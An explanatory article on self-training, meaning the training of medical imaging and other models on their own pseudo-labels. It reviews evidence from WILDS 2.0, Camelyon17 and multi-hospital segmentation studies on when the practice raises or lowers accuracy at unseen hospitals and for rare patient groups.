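# Self-training on model-generated data and accuracy on unseen hospitals, patient groups and domains

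## What is self-training, and what makes a population unseen?

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on labels, text, images or solutions that the model itself, or an earlier version of it, produced. Developers use it because labels are harder to get than data. Hospitals collect chest X-rays and tissue slides through routine care, but a radiologist or pathologist has to label each one before a model can learn from it in the usual way. If a model can supply the missing labels, the archive can be used for training with almost no extra work from experts. The worry is that the model's mistakes also enter the training data, and that they most affect patients unlike those it first learned from, who may be at other hospitals or in groups with few examples in the data.

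### The loop

To build a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, developers might first train it on images from hospital A, each labelled by a radiologist. They then run the model on a larger set of unlabelled X-rays and store its predictions. A prediction they later treat as the true answer is called a pseudo-label. Next, they train again on the radiologists' labels and the pseudo-labels together. The model that produced the pseudo-labels is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The student can serve as the teacher for another round.

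In symbols, the teacher f₀ comes from minimising the error on labelled pairs (x, y). For each unlabelled image u the developers compute ŷ = f₀(u), and the student f₁ then minimises

loss on (x, y) + λ · loss on (u, ŷ),

where λ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. Nothing in the second term depends on the patient's actual condition. Where ŷ is wrong, the student pays a penalty for the right answer. Moafi, Moafi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-training for cross-centre coronary vessel segmentation in X-ray angiography*, use the common name for this problem, confirmation bias.

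How closely the student copies the teacher depends on the method. A hard pseudo-label rounds the teacher's output to yes or no, while a soft one keeps the probability, say 0.7. *CheXFusion* (2023), a chest X-ray classifier, used soft pseudo-labels to fill in findings that outside image collections had never labelled, partly to limit the spread of wrong answers. It followed a method called Noisy Student, which distorts the student's images but leaves the teacher's clean, so the student has to reach the same answer from a distorted image. This is one reason a student can outperform its teacher. Another is that scattered errors tend to cancel out over many images, although an error the teacher makes on every image from a certain scanner does not.

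*Self-evolving vision transformer for chest X-ray diagnosis through knowledge distillation* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to tuberculosis, starting with 3,598 labelled X-rays and adding unlabelled ones in three steps, up to 32,387. It also periodically corrected the student using the original labelled images. On test images from three other hospitals, the model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, rose from 0.948 to 0.974. In the same set-up and with the same starting model, existing methods for learning from unlabelled images got significantly worse after the first batch and never clearly outperformed the starting model.

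### Four kinds of model-made data

In pseudo-labeling, a model labels real patient data, such as an X-ray. For wholly synthetic records, a generative model produces the inputs too, whether they are images, reports or rows of laboratory values. The inputs can therefore be flawed as well as the labels. If the generator never produces examples of a disease, that disease will be missing from the next model's training data. Over repeated rounds, this can lead to model collapse, the progressive loss of rare cases and variety.

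For language models, the most important form of self-training uses reasoning the model wrote itself. The model writes solutions to mathematics problems or programming tasks, and the developers typically train it only on those whose final answer passes a check. This is safer than training on unchecked pseudo-labels, but the check covers only the answer, so it also accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

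Records shaped by a deployed model are the hardest to spot, because self-training can happen without anyone deciding to do it. Suppose a hospital installs a pneumonia detector. A radiologist reads an unclear image with the detector's flag on the screen, accepts the flag, and signs the report. Some years later, a developer extracts labels from the archive and counts that report as a human judgement. Treatment can also distort the record. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the archive shows alarming signs followed by a good outcome.

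### Three senses of "unseen"

A population can be unseen because developers used no data from it. It can also be unseen in a weaker sense, when developers had its images but no labels for them. A group may also be present in the labelled data but so rare that it hardly affects training, as with forty children among twenty thousand adults.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) built test problems of all these types in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. For wildlife photographs, models could use unlabelled images from thousands of extra cameras but none from the test cameras. For tumour detection, they could use unlabelled slides from the test hospital, though not the test slides themselves. For toxic online comments, the groups under test also appeared in the training data.

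Self-training works differently in each case. If hospital B contributes unlabelled images, the student can adapt to B's scanners, but it also learns the teacher's errors on B's patients. If B contributes nothing, any benefit or harm has to carry over from training on other data. For a rare group, the teacher has seen a few true labels, but the many pseudo-labels from the majority may outweigh them.

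### Why hospitals differ

Hospitals differ most obviously in their patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The mean age of patients was 63 at Mount Sinai in New York and 47 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every image from the Indiana network came from an outpatient.

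Equipment varies even inside one building. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pathology laboratories stain tissue by different protocols, which changes the colours on the slide. *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of how to assess clinical AI, also includes coding habits and documentation practices among these differences.

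Statisticians sort such differences by which part of the data changes. Write x for the input, here the image, and y for the true answer. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, while P(y|x), the chance of disease given the image, stays the same. It occurs, for example, when a model trained on middle-aged patients is used in a geriatric ward, if a given shadow is as likely to indicate disease as before but few training images showed old lungs. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call the medical version population shift and warn that good performance is not guaranteed on kinds of variation missing from the training data. Usage varies, however. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) drops the requirement that P(y|x) stay fixed, because an unmeasured factor can change both the patients' characteristics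 and their relation to the outcome.

Label shift is a change in P(y), how common the disease is, while the disease looks the same wherever it occurs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. Suppose a certain shadow shows up on 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. At Mount Sinai a patient with the shadow has pneumonia with probability

0.342 × 0.9 / (0.342 × 0.9 + 0.658 × 0.1) ≈ 82%,

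and at NIH the same sum gives about 10%. A Mount Sinai teacher that labelled NIH's images would therefore hand out far too many positives. Castro and colleagues point to an empirical study in which unlabelled data did lower classification performance when the proportions of the classes differed between the labelled and unlabelled sets.

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between image and label that a different base rate cannot explain. It accounts for part of the difference between Mount Sinai and NIH. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two sites had stricter labels, so the same image could be positive at Mount Sinai and negative at the others. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or re-annotating some of the images.

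### Measuring how well a model does

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model gets right. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it identifies as sick, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it identifies as healthy. All three depend on the threshold above which a score counts as positive. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns a group of patients a 20% risk, about one in five of them will turn out to be ill.

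The measures can move in opposite directions. Zech and colleagues set the threshold at each site to catch 95% of pneumonias. Their NIH-trained model then had an accuracy of 25.5% at NIH and 47.6% at Mount Sinai, which looks like a triumph abroad. Its AUROC had in fact fallen from 0.750 to 0.695. Accuracy went up because Mount Sinai had so many more true cases for a trigger-happy threshold to hit. (At NIH, calling every patient healthy would have scored almost 99%.)

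*NeuroPlast* (2026) gives an example of the reverse. The accuracy of a pneumonia model from Guangzhou dropped from 97.9% to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Its specificity there was only 59.4%, but its AUROC was still 0.949. The model ranked patients well but classified too many as having pneumonia, which a new threshold might largely fix.

### Models get worse at new hospitals anyway

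Zech and colleagues compared each image model's AUROC on new patients from the hospitals it had trained on (in-distribution data) with its AUROC on patients from other hospitals (out-of-distribution data). None of the models had trained on labels it had generated itself.

| Trained on | Tested at home | Tested elsewhere | Significant fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | Yes |
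| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 (Indiana) | No |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 (Indiana) | No |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) | Yes |

The home result was better in three of five comparisons. The other two are weak evidence that performance is stable, since Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error are wide.

The joint model in the bottom row scored 0.931 on the two hospitals pooled, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on NIH alone. It did so well on the pooled data largely because it could tell which hospital an image came from, and the hospital strongly predicts pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone scores 0.861. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by building training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. With equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on images from those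 hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With nearly all cases from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the same two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. A teacher model that relied on this shortcut would reproduce it in its pseudo-labels.

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*. They took a model that Duke University had trained to classify the edges of breast masses and tested it on mammograms from Emory University and the vendor iCAD. AUROC was 0.95 at Duke, 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 on the iCAD images. The Emory set covers only 58 patients, but even the top of its confidence interval, 0.75, is well below Duke's result. Two comparison models fell about as far.

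The drop is common but not universal. Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a top-ranked model*, cite a review in which 81% of algorithms did worse on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.1 AUROC or more. The lung-clot detector they tested in Dresden scored higher there than in development, 0.94 against 0.89.

### The quantity at issue

A poor result at a new hospital therefore says nothing, on its own, about self-training. The relevant comparison is with the parent model, the version before the round of self-training. Let T be a set of outside cases with trustworthy labels and M any of the measures above. The effect of the round is

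Δ = M(f₁, T) − M(f₀, T),

the retrained model's score minus its parent's on the same cases. A negative Δ is a loss.

Suppose the parent scores 90% at its home hospital and 80% at hospital B. If the retrained model scores 93% and 80%, the gap between the hospitals has widened, but accuracy at B has not fallen. If it scores 91% and 77%, accuracy at B has fallen by three points while the developers' own test shows an improvement. Both models also need to be tested on the same cases, because a second set of patients might be easier to diagnose, sicker, or labelled by a stricter radiologist.

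Moafi and colleagues made this comparison for a model that traces the coronary arteries on X-ray films. They measured the overlap between the model's tracing and an expert's with the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1. They retrained the parent on its own pseudo-labels for unlabelled images from an outside collection, XCAD. To help exclude doubtful pixels, they also used an earlier frame of the same film, from before the contrast dye arrived. The score rose from 0.623 to 0.661 on other XCAD images and from 0.541 to 0.574 on XACV, a collection not used to train this model. Averaged over these two collections and the home collection, Δ was +2.7 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 3.2).

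They also trained a control on the home images alone for the same number of extra rounds, and its average fell by 0.6 points. The control helps separate the effect of the pseudo-labels from the effect of longer training.

The gain is mildly surprising because Castro and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that unlabelled images have little to offer in tracing tasks, since the expert's outline comes from the image and more images add no information about how experts draw. The extra frame may partly explain the gain. Another possible explanation is chance variation in training, because Moafi and colleagues trained each model only once and their interval reflects only the choice of test images. This variation can be large at an unseen hospital. When Sagawa and colleagues repeatedly trained an ordinary tumour detector without self-training, its accuracy averaged 90.6% at the training hospitals,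 with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs, and 82.0% at the held-out hospital, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points.

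## Does training on its own labels lower a model's accuracy at a held-out hospital?

Self-training can lower a model's accuracy at a held-out hospital, but the effect depends heavily on the method. The most direct experiment on the question comes from WILDS 2.0, a 2021 benchmark by Sagawa and colleagues. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch lowered a tumour detector's accuracy by more than ten points at a hospital whose labels it never saw, while Noisy Student raised it. The baseline was an ordinary tumour detector whose accuracy at that hospital varied widely from run to run.

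### Five Dutch hospitals

The slides come from Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph-node sections from breast cancer patients at five hospitals in the Netherlands. Pathologists examine such sections to see whether the cancer has spread. The benchmark cuts each slide into patches 96 pixels wide, and the model predicts whether the central 32-by-32-pixel square of each patch contains any tumour.

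Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 supplied 302,436 labelled patches for training. Hospital 5 supplied 85,054 labelled patches for the final test. It also supplied 600,030 unlabelled patches from 90 slides not used in the test. The self-training methods could use these unlabelled patches, so hospital 5 was unseen only in the weaker sense that they had none of its labels.

Hospital 4 was for tuning. Self-training has more settings than ordinary training, such as how confident the model must be before its prediction counts, and a developer moving into a new hospital has no labels there with which to choose them. Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random combinations of settings for each method, kept the one that did best on hospital 4's labelled patches, and used the same patches to decide when to stop training. That is realistic, but hospital 4 may be a poor stand-in for hospital 5. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues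 (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, tested an ordinary detector from the original benchmark that scored 88.7% at hospital 4 and 63.1% at hospital 5. (Tuning on the training hospitals has its own danger, since it can favour models that have trained too long to do well at hospital 5, as *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) found.)

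The data also contain a strong label shift. Half of the labelled patches show tumour, while the unlabelled patches are drawn at random from whole slides, where about 5% of patches show tumour.

### How the methods work

Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student all minimise the sum given earlier, the loss on labelled images plus λ times the loss on pseudo-labelled ones. All three use hard pseudo-labels and train on images distorted by random changes to colour, contrast and angle and by a blanked-out square. They differ mainly in when they produce the pseudo-labels.

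**Pseudo-Label** does it continuously. A network trains in batches, small sets of images after each of which its weights change slightly. For every batch, the current model predicts tumour or normal for each distorted unlabelled patch. It drops predictions below a confidence threshold, somewhere between 0.7 and 0.95, and trains on the rest as if they were true. The next batch gets its pseudo-labels from the updated model. Because early predictions are mostly wrong, their weight grows from zero over the first 40% of training:

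λ(t) = λ · min(t / 0.4T, 1),

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps.

**FixMatch** also produces new pseudo-labels for every batch, but it makes two versions of each unlabelled patch. The model labels one version, which is either unchanged or mirrored, then trains to give the same label to the other, which is heavily distorted. The weight λ is constant from the start, on the reasoning that an untrained model is rarely confident enough to pass the threshold, so few pseudo-labels count early on.

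**Noisy Student** first trains a teacher to completion on the labelled patches. In this experiment, the first teacher was the supervised baseline. The teacher labels all the unlabelled patches once, with no confidence threshold, and those labels stay fixed while a student trains to completion on both sets. In addition to the distortions, the student trains with half of its final features switched off at random. It then becomes the teacher for a second round. Noisy Student is therefore the only one of these methods with a parent model in the strict sense. For the others, the baseline is a control trained without the unlabelled patches.

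### Gains at home, losses at hospital 5

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between training runs in brackets.

| Method | Hospitals 1–3 | Hospital 5 | Change at hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 90.6 (1.2) | 82.0 (7.4) | |
| Pseudo-Label | 91.3 (1.3) | 67.7 (8.2) | −14.3 |
| FixMatch | 91.3 (1.1) | 71.0 (4.9) | −11.0 |
| Noisy Student | 93.2 (0.5) | 86.7 (1.7) | +4.7 |
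| SwAV pre-training | 92.3 (0.4) | 91.4 (2.0) | +9.4 |

A developer who tested only at hospitals 1 to 3 would have seen Pseudo-Label and FixMatch improve on the baseline by 0.7 points. That gain is too small to mean much, and the developer would have had no warning of what happened at hospital 5.

SwAV trained the network on the same unlabelled patches by having it sort distorted versions of each patch into the same cluster, without predicting whether the patch showed tumour. The network then learned to recognise tumours using labels from hospitals 1 to 3. This nearly closed the gap between the hospitals, so hospital 5's images did contain useful information.

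Sagawa and colleagues trained three to ten models per method, depending on the dataset. The standard error of a difference between two averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/n), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and n is the number of runs per method. Pseudo-Label's loss of 14.3 points against the baseline has a standard error of 6.4 points with three runs or 3.5 with ten, so the loss is 2.2 or 4.1 standard errors. FixMatch's loss is 2.1 or 3.9 standard errors. Both losses are probably real, though three runs would leave some doubt. Noisy Student's gain is only 1.1 or 2.0 standard errors and could be luck. Its smaller spread is still valuable, because a developer releases a single model, whose accuracy may differ from the average.

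The experiment had only one test hospital, with ten labelled slides, so these results reflect variation in training, not variation between hospitals. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology models, notes that the tumour patches from each Camelyon17 hospital are concentrated in two or three slides. The experiment shows that a large hidden loss can happen, but not how often.

Distorting the training images, a much simpler technique than self-training, raised the baseline's accuracy at hospital 5 by 11.2 points, from 70.8%. The distortions imitate differences in staining, among other things. Pseudo-Label used the same distortions but scored lower than the baseline trained without them.

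### Is the speed of updating to blame?

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating pseudo-labels with every batch may harm performance on new data. In FixMatch, a mistake in one batch alters the model that labels the next, so errors can reinforce themselves. Noisy Student uses labels from a fully trained model and updates them only between rounds.

The explanation is plausible, but the methods differ in several other ways, and Rusak and colleagues found the opposite when they varied only how often the teacher was updated. They adapted an image classifier to photographs with artificial damage such as blur and noise. Its error score (lower is better) was 69.5 before adaptation. The score fell to 54.0 with a fixed teacher, 49.7 when the teacher was updated after each pass through the data, and 49.2 when it was updated after every step. However, their classifier had finished its ordinary training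 before it produced any pseudo-labels, while FixMatch started with an untrained network. Perhaps the problem is starting to use pseudo-labels too early, and fast updates do little harm once the labels are reasonably good.

Another possible explanation is batch normalisation, which rescales a network's features using the average and variance of the current batch. Pseudo-Label normalised labelled and unlabelled patches together, and FixMatch did the same with labelled and heavily distorted patches. Noisy Student and SwAV kept the two sets apart. Sagawa and colleagues also tested DANN and CORAL, which use no pseudo-labels but train the network to represent patches from different hospitals alike. Both also mixed the batches, and scored 68.4% and 77.9% respectively at hospital 5. All four methods that mixed the batches did worse than the baseline, while Noisy Student and SwAV did better.

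CORAL's drop is within the noise, but DANN's is nearly as large as Pseudo-Label's, so a method can do badly at hospital 5 without training on its own labels. The label shift may be part of the reason. With seven unlabelled patches for every labelled one, a ratio within the range covered by the tuning, only about 11% of a mixed batch shows tumour, compared with half of the test set. Normalisation averages from such batches would fit the test patches badly. Making a set with 5% tumour look like one with 50% could also make it harder for the model to tell patches with tumour from those without. No controlled test supports either explanation. Such a test would have to change only the normalisation or only the class mix.

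FixMatch outperformed the baseline at recognising objects in sketches after training on photographs, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain its result at hospital 5. But the sketch test gave FixMatch two advantages that it lacked at hospital 5: the models started from weights already trained on a large photograph collection, and the tuning used labelled sketches.

### Countries, wheat fields and molecules

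Outside pathology the results were mostly worse. The scores below are all on held-out data, and higher is better.

| Task | Source of unlabelled data | Baseline | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth in other countries (correlation) | Test countries | 0.49 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Wheat heads in other fields (accuracy, %) | Test fields | 50.5 | 42.7 | – | 49.3 |
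| Activity of new molecules (average precision, %) | Test molecule families | 28.3 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 |
| Land use in later years (worst region, %) | Test years | 34.8 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 |
| Animals at other cameras (macro F1, %) | Extra cameras | 32.2 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| Toxic comments (worst group, %) | Extra comments | 66.6 | 66.9 | – | – |
| Product reviews (10th-percentile reviewer, %) | Test reviewers | 54.2 | 52.3 | – | – |

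Noisy Student's gain on land use is the only clear improvement. Several of the losses are within the variation between runs, but the losses on molecules are larger than that. The standard deviation there was only 0.1, and Pseudo-Label lost almost a third of the baseline's score.

In PovertyMap, a model estimates an area's wealth from satellite images. FixMatch's score fell in the training countries as well, from 0.66 to 0.54, so an ordinary test would have exposed the problem. Noisy Student's score fell to 0.61 there. Even SwAV, which did so well at hospital 5, scored below the baseline in the new countries, at 0.45. The wheat results look more like those in pathology, where an ordinary test would have missed the loss. Noisy Student rose from 77.8% to 78.8% in familiar fields and fell by 1.2 points in new ones, although a drop that small could be chance.

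These results also suggest that update speed isn't the whole explanation. Noisy Student didn't help with wheat or molecules, even though it updated its labels just as slowly as it did for tumours. Sagawa and colleagues point to image distortion, which they used for tumours but not for the other two. They left it out for wheat because cropping or shifting an image would also change the correct answer, and for molecules because there are few good distortions. Without distortion, training is less likely to teach the student model anything the teacher model hadn't already learned.

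The wildlife task is the closest match to a hospital that contributed no data, since the unlabelled images came from other cameras. No method improved on the baseline. When Sagawa and colleagues gave the same extra images their true labels, the score rose from 32.2 to 44.0. True labels also raised the land-use score, from 34.8 to 58.7. The models therefore learned little from the pseudo-labels compared with what they could have learned from these images.

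### Adapting a finished model

Rusak and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion with a different method. They adapted trained models to unlabelled images from the new setting, without using the original training data again. On most networks they adjusted only the parameters that scale and shift the features after each normalisation step. In one common network, these make up about 5,300 of more than 20 million parameters. Adjusting so few limits the damage a bad pseudo-label can do.

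They also changed the loss. If the student gives a pseudo-label probability p, the usual penalty is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. A single wrong pseudo-label that the student rightly doubts can then dominate an update. Their robust version uses

(1 − p^q) / q,

with q between 0 and 1. At p = 0.01 the usual penalty is 4.6, while the robust one with q = 0.8 is 1.2 and can never exceed 1.25. As an alternative they tried entropy minimisation, which simply trains the model to be surer of whatever it already predicts.

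On Camelyon17, accuracy at hospital 5 rose from 63.1% to 91.0% with robust pseudo-labels and to 91.6% with entropy minimisation. Most of that gain came from recomputing the averages and variances used for normalisation from the new images, which gave 88.0% without any pseudo-labels. Self-training added the other 3.0 to 3.6 points. The starting model was also weak on images from the training hospitals, where the same recomputation raised its accuracy from 81.4% to 97.8%. These results come from a single model.

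Self-training brought no gain when the test images came from a mix of many domains. Accuracy went from 29.7% to 29.4% on microscope images from many laboratory batches, and from 52.9% to about 52% on satellite images from several regions. Rusak and colleagues think their methods need enough images from each domain and a shift that affects all the images in the same way, as a change of hospital does. They may be right, but a gain is still possible with mixed domains, since Noisy Student did improve accuracy on the satellite task in WILDS 2.0. The cautious choice for a hospital group with a pooled archive is to adapt the model to each site separately and check the results at each one.

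Adapting to the most severely damaged photographs also lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean ones, from 74.2% to 69.8% with robust pseudo-labels and to 68.0% with entropy minimisation. The model improved in the new setting and got worse in the original one, the reverse of what happened with Pseudo-Label and FixMatch in pathology. Its calibration also worsened, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy on damaged photographs rising from 2.3 to 10.6 points even as accuracy improved.

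Training on its own labels can make a model less accurate when most of those labels are wrong, but there is no simple cut-off for the starting error above which this happens. In the study, self-training cut the strongest classifier's error on clip art from 45.0% to 37.9% but raised its error on infographics from 77.9% to 94.3%. A weaker classifier started with a higher error on the same infographics, 88.1%, and improved to 83.2%.

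### Multi-hospital tests since 2025

The clearest recent result comes from *Semi‐Supervised Learning Allows for Improved Segmentation With Reduced Annotations of Brain Metastases* (Ottesen, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which trained networks to outline tumours on brain MRI scans. The study used up to 105 labelled scans, a fifth of which were kept for validation, and 519 unlabelled scans, all from Stanford. The unseen hospitals, in Oslo, at UCSF and at Yale, contributed neither labels nor images to training.

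In cross-pseudo supervision, two networks train together and each uses the other's outlines as extra labels. In mean teacher, a student network learns to match a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student's. The table gives Dice scores, averaged over five training runs, with all 105 labelled scans and with 52 of them.

| Test hospital | Supervised (105) | Mean teacher (105) | Cross-pseudo (105) | Supervised (52) | Mean teacher (52) | Cross-pseudo (52) |
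|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Oslo | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| UCSF | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Yale | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Cross-pseudo supervision improved the average at every hospital. With 52 labelled scans, the gains were statistically significant at all four hospitals and larger outside Stanford than at Stanford. With 105, the gains were smaller and significant at only two hospitals. Mean teacher with 105 scans did slightly better at Stanford and slightly worse or the same elsewhere. This weakly resembles the WILDS pattern, but the differences are well within the spread between runs.

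Ottesen and colleagues then retrained the networks on data from UCSF. Cross-pseudo supervision again raised the average score at all four hospitals, but only the 14.9% gain at Yale was significant. The self-training networks had a higher learning rate than the supervised ones, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of self-training. Still, cross-pseudo supervision, which produces new labels at every step as FixMatch does, raised scores at hospitals that contributed no training data. One likely reason is that the networks were labelling scans from the same hospital that supplied their true labels. Together with the coronary artery results of Moafi and colleagues, this is decent evidence that self-training can help with outlining tasks at new hospitals.

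Much other recent work compares semi-supervised methods with each other. *Diverse Teaching and Label Propagation for Generic Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) reports a Dice score of 85.46% on heart MRI from several centres, 9.81 points above a general semi-supervised method and 0.94 above one designed for differences between sites. This suggests that allowing for site differences matters a lot. But the rival methods also learn from unlabelled scans, so the margins don't measure how much a model gains or loses by training on its own labels.

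Some published gains may also be inflated. Li and Qin (2026, *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results for Semi-Supervised 3D Medical Image Segmentation?*) note that several standard datasets have no separate validation set, so some researchers pick their best model on the test set, and later researchers have to do the same to compete. Li and Qin recommend reporting the final model's results from several runs, which are closer to what a hospital without test labels would get.

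A test set from many institutions can also be less varied than it sounds. In a study of breast cancer slides, *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators*, Zhaksylyk, Imasheva and colleagues (2026) combined three labelled collections, but one of them, TCGA, supplied 98.7% of the test patches and 98% of the labelled training patches. TCGA includes many hospitals, but the split separates patients, not hospitals, so the same hospital can appear in both the training and test sets. A high score on that test would be weak evidence of accuracy at a new hospital. They use another collection, BRACS, to check performance across institutions.

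The terms "self-learning" and "self-trained" can also mislead, because they have other meanings. *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization*, by Wu, Yao and colleagues, uses "self-learning" to mean repeatedly sorting patients into groups, based on hospital records, and training a classifier for each group. Pathology foundation models, which are large networks used as a starting point for many tasks, are "self-trained" in another sense. *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data* (2025) describes the usual method, self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's description of the same piece of tissue. Like SwAV, this involves no guesses about disease, so SwAV's good result at hospital 5 is a more relevant precedent for these models than results from training on a model's own labels.

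Pathology foundation models are still sensitive to differences between hospitals, as *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) concludes. In October 2026, *PRISM* tested eight such models on every pairing of the Camelyon17 hospitals, training a classifier at one and testing it at another. The classifier's calibration depended mostly on the test hospital. Neither benchmark compares a tumour classifier before and after training on its own labels, so the size and direction of that effect remain unknown for current pathology models.

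## Why do some patient groups gain from self-training while others lose?

A group tends to gain from self-training if the teacher already labels most of its cases correctly, and to lose if the teacher often gets them wrong. Even a small group can do well if its images resemble those of a larger group that the teacher handles well. Most of the evidence comes from photographs and online comments. The mathematical results conflict on how often a student repeats its teacher's mistakes.

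### How mistakes reinforce themselves

Small children have a large thymus, a gland in the upper chest, and a model trained mostly on adults might mistake its shadow for pneumonia. Suppose this model is the teacher, and it labels 300 of 1,000 X-rays of healthy children as pneumonia. The student then learns from those 300 examples that a thymus is a sign of pneumonia. If the student labels the next batch, it repeats the mistake with more confidence, which is called error reinforcement or confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that simple pseudo-labelling overfits to wrong labels in this way.

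The usual defence against wrong labels is a confidence threshold, which works only if the teacher assigns low confidence to its wrong labels. But a teacher trained on very few examples of a thymus may label one wrongly with high confidence. If 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and 90% of the wrong labels but only half of the correct ones pass the threshold, 270 wrong and 350 correct labels remain. The share of wrong labels rises from 30% to 44%.

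*DualFete* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports confident mistakes of this kind in models that outline structures in medical scans. With 16 labelled heart scans, existing teacher-student methods settled into consistent errors over large areas, and the accuracy of their pseudo-labels hardly changed during training. That demonstration used a single unlabelled scan, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is. Yi and colleagues argue that thresholds aren't enough, because the student gets no feedback on whether a pseudo-label has made it better or worse.

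One remedy for wrong pseudo-labels is to check each update against true labels. The student learns from some of the teacher's pseudo-labels and is then tested on labelled scans. If its error falls, the teacher becomes more likely to produce similar labels, and if its error rises, the teacher becomes less likely to. This check can only catch mistakes that affect the student's error on the labelled scans, so a mistake about children may go uncorrected if none of those scans show children.

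Arazo and colleagues reduced the problem more simply, by including a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch and by blending pairs of images and their labels. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that error reinforcement gets worse as labels become scarcer, and that better pseudo-labels help most early in training. Both findings suggest that rare patient groups are at a disadvantage, because they have few labels and therefore poor early pseudo-labels.

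### A limit on each group's error

*The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) derives a separate limit on the student's error for each group. It analyses an idealised process in which the teacher trains on the labelled data until it stops improving, then labels the remaining data once. The student then trains on all of it. The paper describes this as a worst case, since most practical methods keep revising their labels.

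With probability at least 1 − δ, the student's error on a group is at most

e · (N_U / N) + s + √(2 log(4/δ) / N).

Here e is the teacher's error rate on the group, and N_U / N is the share of the group's N examples that have no true label. Their product is the share of the group's labels in the student's training data that are wrong. Zhu and colleagues identify this share as the main source of differences between groups.

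The term s is the chance that a label drawn at random from the teacher's predicted probabilities differs from the most likely label, so it is smaller when the pseudo-labels are sharper. A soft label that gives the most likely label a probability of 0.7 contributes 0.3, and a hard label contributes 0.

The last term shrinks as N, the number of independent examples, grows. Near-copies of the same image add little to N. A group that resembles another can also benefit from that group's examples, which raises its effective N above the number of examples it actually has.

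Consider two groups with 100 labelled and 9,900 unlabelled cases each, hard pseudo-labels and δ = 0.05. The last term is 3 percentage points for both. If the teacher is wrong on 5% of one group and 20% of the other, the limits are about 8% and 23%, and the whole difference comes from the teacher's error rate.

These figures are only rough upper limits. The square-root term assumes a classifier fixed in advance, but the student is trained to fit those same examples. A full treatment would add a term for the model's flexibility, and that term can be large for a deep network.

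Zhu and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the student's error, which implies that a student that copies its teacher closely inherits nearly all of the teacher's error. But this assumes that the student's disagreements with the teacher are unrelated to the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher is wrong on 20% of cases in a yes-or-no task and the student disagrees with it on 2% of cases. The student's error is 21.2% if those disagreements are scattered at random, but 18% if they all fall on the teacher's mistakes. The theories that favour self-training give conditions under which the disagreements fall on the mistakes.

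### Measuring who benefits

To compare groups, Zhu and colleagues introduced the benefit ratio:

BR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (ideal accuracy − accuracy before).

A group's benefit ratio is its accuracy gain from self-training divided by the gain it would get if all the data had true labels. Both gains are measured against a model trained only on the labelled data. Suppose self-training raises a group's accuracy from 90% to 93%, and true labels would raise it to 95%. The group's benefit ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. If another group falls from 60% to 55%, and true labels would have raised it to 80%, its ratio is −5/20, or −0.25.

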